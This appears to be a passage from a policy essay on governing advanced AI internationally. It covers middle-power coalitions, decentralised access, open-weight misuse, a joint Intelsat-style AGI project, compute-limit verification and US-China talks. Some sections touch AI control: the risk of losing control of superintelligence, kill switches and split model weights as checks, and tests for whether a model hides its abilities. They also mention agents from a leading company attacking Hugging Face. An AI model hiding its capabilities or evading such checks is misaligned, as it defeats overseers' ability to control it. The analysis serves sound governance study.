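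A middle power can bargain with its patron as long as both superpowers are still in the race, because it could change sides. Forethought's plan for middle powers relies on this leverage. They would threaten to move closer to China if America refused them the AI they need for their security. A balance between two superpowers therefore gives smaller countries some protection, but they would lose it if one side won, which is when they would need it most.

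Under Forethought's plan, middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could, mainly by insisting on access to frontier AI. They would then use that leverage to make sure that any American or Chinese superintelligence would refuse to help disempower them.

The leader might accept such a limit to calm other governments, which fear that America would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls this "trampling". It suggests remedies such as changing the rules on war powers and writing respect for sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. A written rule would reassure Canada, for example, only if Canadian inspectors could check that the Pentagon's AI also followed it.

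### Could middle powers stop the race?

A related proposal would have middle powers refuse the wager and try to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would sign a binding agreement and start without American or Chinese support. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of those countries' AI services. Penalties would increase from tighter export controls to sanctions, broad embargoes and eventually economic isolation. A country could avoid these measures by accepting inspections.

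The threat has some force because no country makes advanced chips alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips use, Japanese firms supply essential chemicals, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. American AI companies also want foreign customers to help pay for their data centres.

But several things limit this leverage:

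- ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them.
- Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on America for their defence.
- China has never received ASML's most advanced machines, so refusing to sell them would hurt America more. Members might end up helping China win.
- Like a blockade of Taiwan, an embargo would work too slowly to stop an intelligence explosion already under way.

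The last limit means that members would have to act early, before most of their voters believed in the danger.

Even so, the coalition wouldn't need a high chance of success to be worth joining. Suppose success would preserve Canada's independence, while failure would anger America and leave Canada only a 20% chance of keeping it. Since the wager gives Canada a 34% chance, joining makes sense if the coalition has at least a 17% chance of succeeding. If Canada trusted America to respect its independence with 90% probability instead of 60%, that threshold would rise to 38%. America's conduct towards its allies therefore affects how many of them have a reason to obstruct it.

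The coalition's chance of success depends on who joins, so each government would prefer the others to go first. America could also offer the Netherlands unusually good access to its AI in return for staying out. A coalition of ten countries with no special role in chips might then have less influence than the Netherlands alone.

### Spreading AI more widely

Decentralists would rather give many people and institutions the means to protect themselves than rely on a few governments to restrain each other. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants society to develop technologies that help defenders faster, preferably ones that don't need a central authority. Better air filtration would protect people from a virus whoever released it, and secure software protects its users from both criminals and governments.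 In Deudney's terms, Buterin wants technology to provide restraints like those mountains and oceans once provided.

Many decentralists' plans include open-weight models because people can run them on their own computers. Neither the US government nor a company in San Francisco can switch off a model that a hospital in Nairobi has already downloaded. But the hospital still depends on somebody else to train the next one. Companies such as DeepSeek could stop publishing their best models, and even many older ones would offer little protection against a superintelligence.

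*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to frontier AI. Stanger's essay, published on September 7, 2026, offers a more detailed design. She wants people to be able to take their history with an AI system to a competitor, as they can with a phone number. Operators would have to prove what their machines were running without reading what users did on them. No company would control the whole network, because local institutions such as public libraries would run their own AI under their own boards. A county historical society might have a model specialised in its land records and newspapers, and would retire the model after three years unless the board renewed it.

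She estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full network $50 billion to $75 billion over five. At the upper end, the full network would cost $15 billion a year, about 2% of what the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

Her evidence comes mostly from Taiwan. When fake investment adverts spread there in 2024, the government asked 447 representative citizens to discuss what platforms should do, and it used their conclusions in a new law within months. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, also says that public trust in government rose from about 9% in 2014 to more than 70% by 2020. Other events in those years may have contributed to that rise, and Tang helped to run the programme. These cases show that ordinary people can make sensible rules for technology, but they don't show that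 a network of libraries could restrain a superpower.

Stanger wants an exception to openness for the most dangerous capabilities. People would have to prove who and where they were before using them, because nobody should help an anonymous stranger make a pathogen. Somebody would still have to decide which capabilities were dangerous and who could use them. Her plan could take a great deal of ordinary power away from AI companies, but whoever controlled the most dangerous capabilities would keep the power that worries people most.

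### If attack is easier than defence

The strongest reply to those who want AI capability spread widely is that doing so makes catastrophe more likely when attackers have the advantage. Good encryption protects defenders because it is available to everybody and very hard to break, but there may be no equivalent protection against engineered diseases. A single weapon with no effective defence would be enough to make wide access disastrous.

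How good a defence must be depends on what happens when it fails. If criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into companies and defenders stop 99% of them, ten succeed, which is expensive but something a country can recover from. If ten people try to start a pandemic and defenders have the same 99% chance of stopping each one, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With 100 attempts, the chance is 63%.

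Waiting also makes control harder. If better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to train, a government that could have watched a few giant data centres may later have to watch thousands of small ones. People who care about privacy therefore have some reason to accept strict limits on a few companies now.

Decentralists can reply that concentrated AI isn't safe either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading company, not from someone who had downloaded an open model. Defenders also need good AI. A hospital can't use a model to find security flaws in its software if only the government and a few favoured companies can use the model. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) asks how society can supply enough safety as technology gives people more power to do good and harm. Restricting access is one way, but it can keep safety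 tools from people who need them.

The reply about attack seems convincing for engineered pandemics but much less so for most software. It is also a better argument for limiting particular capabilities than for giving everything to one government. But such limits are hard to enforce on a downloadable model, because a user can remove its safeguards with further training.

### What evidence on misuse would decide

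Controlled experiments could test how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers could ask novices to grow a harmless virus, randomly giving half of them an AI model and the rest only a search engine. If the AI group did far better, the case for restricting such models would be much stronger. If both groups failed, open release would look safer, but researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

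They could also test whether developers can make open models permanently safe. A developer might leave dangerous virology out of the training data, and outside experts could then try to put it back. The precaution would be nearly worthless if this took them a weekend, but if it took a well-equipped team a year, the developer could probably release the model without helping many amateurs.

Anthropic's partners got Claude Mythos Preview early, and open-weight models are only a few months behind the leaders. Once an open-weight model is as good as Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, researchers could use this as a natural experiment, comparing break-ins at organisations that had fixed their software with break-ins at those that hadn't. If the first group stayed safe, giving defenders a short head start before wide release would look like a good policy. If attackers got into both groups,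 defenders would need a longer head start, or developers shouldn't release the weights at all.

A few years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence that open models are safe. If they created a 2% chance of catastrophe every year, there would be an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one.

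## Could shared control or an agreed slowdown replace a dominant power?

A government that decided some kinds of AI were too dangerous to build could enforce a ban only within its own borders, while a dominant power could enforce one everywhere. Several governments might be able to do this together, either by building the most powerful AI jointly and forbidding everyone else to build it, or by agreeing that everyone should go more slowly. No single country would rule the world, but somebody might still need overwhelming power to enforce the arrangement.

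### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out the philosopher William MacAskill's unusually concrete plan for a joint project, including a draft treaty. He models the project on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites under an interim agreement that they later renegotiated.

The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder, but it could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. Any other country, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would promise not to train any other model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations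 without the project's approval.

MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because it would leave time to pause for safety, as a long lead would in Aschenbrenner's plan. A monopoly could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI while speeding up others.

Countries outside the project that obeyed the training limit and didn't attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that broke the rules from all AI-related trade.

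America would have to give up some control, but it would get foreign money, foreign researchers and priority access to the best chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if America went ahead alone. MacAskill thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because he isn't asking America for much.

Under his proposed voting rules, the United States would give up little control. It would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules it must follow, would need two-thirds.

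America and the other founders would together have 67% of the vote, just enough to pass anything they agreed on even if China, India, France, Brazil and everyone else voted against it.

The rule that companies could buy shares but not vote makes this worse. If their votes were left out of the count, along with those attached to the 10% for countries in good standing, companies would have to buy only 12 of the 23 points on sale for America to hold two-thirds of the remaining votes by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine, to agree. The draft treaty leaves out that requirement, which may be the most important one in the plan.

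### Who would check the project?

The first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Its board would decide what rules the AI followed. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the AI might give the board a decisive strategic advantage. The board could hand power back to everyone else, but nobody could force it to.

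A project like that would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Even without an intelligence explosion, MacAskill's project would be a dominant power run by a committee, because it would set limits for the whole world and punish countries that ignored them. He acknowledges that the plan would let America entrench its dominance in AI.

A committee is still safer than a single government in one respect, because eight other governments would have a reason to object if an American president wanted to use the AI to stay in power. But bringing in more countries leaves fewer outside with any leverage. Forethought notes that outsiders could threaten war or cut off chip parts to get access to a single country's AI, but that this would be less likely to work against a group that had more military power and owned the whole chip supply chain. Most of the checks would therefore have to come from inside the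 group.

MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece, so that no country could use a stored copy alone.

These checks might work, but they have drawbacks. If any one of nine governments could shut the project down, and each had a 3% chance of misusing its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 24%. MacAskill suspects that America wouldn't accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Splitting the weights mostly protects stored copies, because somebody has to put the pieces together to run the model. Whoever controlled the building then might be able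 to copy the model.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global body, partly because a global body might be friendlier to authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters, and that extending the vote to all eight billion people would add much less. That may be true if voting is meant to bring in different opinions. But a Nigerian might want a vote because the project could harm Nigeria, and the variety of Canadian opinion wouldn't help with that. MacAskill acknowledges that his plan underrepresents most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the best that America would accept.

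The arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Members would agree permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. America accepted a smaller share of the votes when Intelsat's members wrote their permanent agreement. But five years after AGI, the project's largest shareholder might be able to ignore the other members, a power that satellites didn't give America.

MacAskill supports the plan tentatively. He has become more hesitant since first writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI safe. If both are true, well-regulated companies look better, and a world monopoly looks like a large risk for a small benefit.

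### Slowing down together

Other proposals would limit what everyone builds. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading companies carried on. Rendall and colleagues list the letter among calls for international restrictions or a worldwide moratorium. Their list also includes MacAskill's 2026 proposal for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

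Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026, also wants to keep a lead over China. How long the lead lasted would depend on who slowed down. Suppose America is seven months ahead. If America stops and China continues at full speed, China catches up in seven months. If America works at half speed instead, China catches up in 14 months. If both work at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, and China needs 14 months to reach the level America has today.

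A slowdown by America alone could therefore last a while, but not indefinitely. These numbers might understate how long, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy.

An equal slowdown would leave China in second place. Beijing might accept this if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared American dominance, or if it got something in return, such as better chips. But on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an American proposal to slow down was another way to stay ahead.

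Evenly matched rivals would find it easier to agree on a slowdown, since neither would be giving up a chance to catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is also most stable when neither side leads. Advocates of a slowdown who insist on keeping a large lead may make an agreement harder to reach.

### Verifying a limit on computing power

Rendall and colleagues question whether anyone could verify such an agreement and whether governments would accept the monitoring. Computing power is the obvious thing to limit because it depends on physical chips, and a large training run needs too many of them to hide in a small building. Training a model with 10^27 operations in 100 days would take roughly 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

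Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories, visit the data centres where owners say the chips are, and look for any that are missing. They would also have to check what the chips are being used for.

No count of chips would be perfect. Suppose a country owned three million chips and inspectors couldn't account for 2% of them. A secret project with those 60,000 chips would need about 16 months to reach 10^27 operations. If the inspectors could discover the project within six months, other countries would have about ten months to respond, and the agreement would be reasonably safe.

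Better algorithms would shorten that time. The next table assumes they halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability every eight months, though the true rate is uncertain.

| Years after the agreement | H100s needed to match the original model in 100 days | Time needed with 60,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 16 months |
| 2 | 36,000 | 2 months |
| 4 | 4,500 | About a week |
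| 6 | 570 | About a day |

By the second year, a cheat could finish before the inspectors noticed. The governments could lower the limit, as MacAskill's treaty allows, but it would have to fall by a factor of 64 in four years. The limit would then be close to outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and inspectors would have to watch far more data centres, most of them doing harmless work.

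How much this matters depends on how far today's models are from a dangerous one. If building a superintelligence takes a hundred times as much computing power as the limit allows, the same rate of progress would take more than four years to bring it within the limit. An intelligence explosion would undermine the limit much faster. MacAskill thinks algorithms could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year, which would let three H100s do the work of 290,000.

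A slowdown might also delay better algorithms. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and MacAskill's treaty would require anyone training a large model to accept oversight to check that it couldn't do much AI research by itself. If such a rule worked, it would probably slow progress more than a limit on training alone, since it would block the feedback loop that makes progress explosive. But research ideas can be sent by email, so nobody could inspect them the way they inspect chips. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

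China's own chip industry adds another difficulty. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. Inspectors would need only American help to count the chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan, but they would need access to Chinese factories to count Chinese chips.

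More capable AI might also help inspectors, for instance by comparing electricity bills, shipping records and satellite images faster than people can, but relying on this would be unwise until someone has shown that it works.

### Sharing safety research with a rival

Governments could start by sharing methods for keeping AI under control, which requires no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Better Soviet safeguards benefited the United States too, because they made it less likely that a rogue Soviet officer would start a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same applies to AI, because no country has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. If one country publishes a way to keep AI under control, the others will probably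 use it.

The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted.

A rough example shows when sharing would still be worth it for America. Suppose America has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control of it. China has a 40% chance of being first and, because its methods are worse, a 20% chance of losing control. The total risk that either country loses control is 14%. If America shares its methods and China becomes just as careful, the total falls to 10%, but the chance that China wins and stays in control rises from 32% to 36%. America should share as long as it thinks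 losing control is worse than a Chinese victory.

Now suppose the methods also speed up China's work, so that each country has an even chance of being first. The total risk of losing control is still 10%, but the chance of a controlled Chinese victory rises to 45%. Sharing then makes sense only if losing control is more than about three times as bad as a Chinese victory. Many people would say that it is, since everyone might die, but some American officials might disagree.

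The kind of research therefore matters. Tests that reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities are mainly protective, because they show a developer when to stop and do little to make the model stronger. Methods that make models more obedient are harder to classify.

Shared safety research could also make racing look less frightening, and so make a pause harder to agree on. But if the countries are going to race anyway, it is better that they do so with good safety methods. Sharing research also shows a rival that a country isn't bent on winning whatever the risks. As an early step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety.

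### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the US and Chinese governments have mostly agreed to talk. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same plans but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither commits either government to building less.

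The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, the Chinese government might think it was under attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

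Bessent was a little more ambitious on November 10, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest form of sharing safety research. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

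Ten days later, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account called for AI to stay under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but its only public source is the US side's description.

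Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has to approve 100 AI-selected targets an hour is involved, but he has only 36 seconds for each and probably isn't deciding much. Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody defined which decisions must stay with people.

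Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he spoke against global regulation, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may want each country to write its own rules, which would fit what his government has done at home. On December 3 his officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

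American and Chinese officers continued military talks in November, meeting in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress was slow even though ships and aircraft are much easier to watch than AI and the two sides have discussed them for years, so a quick agreement on AI limits seems unlikely.

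Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree an AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek article on Enikos.gr that relays a Politico report, says he would need approval from America and China, and few people know what the pact would contain.

### Which steps need an enforcer

Some of these steps would need no enforcement, because a country gains from taking them even if its rival doesn't. Others would tempt countries to cheat, so someone would have to enforce them.

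| Step | Reason to comply without being forced | If a country breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety tests | A rival's accident could harm everyone | Others can stop sharing |
| Reporting incidents | A misunderstanding could start a war | Others stop trusting the channel |
| Human control of military decisions | Commanders don't want to lose control, but may want speed more | Outsiders might never know |
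| Limits on computing power | Fear of losing control, or of restarting the race | Others must find the project and respond |
| A joint AGI monopoly | A share of the benefits | Members must cut off the offender or use force |

A dominant power wouldn't help much with the third step. It could inspect a weapon's software, but it couldn't easily tell whether an officer had thought about a decision or just pressed a button.

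America and China might be able to enforce a limit on computing power without a dominant power, because each could threaten to start racing again if the other cheated. The threat works only while cheating takes longer than detecting it, and only against a country that would lose something from a renewed race.

A small country or a company with 570 chips might not care whether the superpowers started racing again. If 570 chips were enough to build a dangerous AI, as they would be after six years in the example above, America and China would have to find the project and shut it down. They would need the same surveillance and ability to strike inside other countries that a single hegemon would need. An agreed slowdown could postpone this problem for some years, giving researchers time to develop better defences and safety methods that would make a single hidden project less of a threat.
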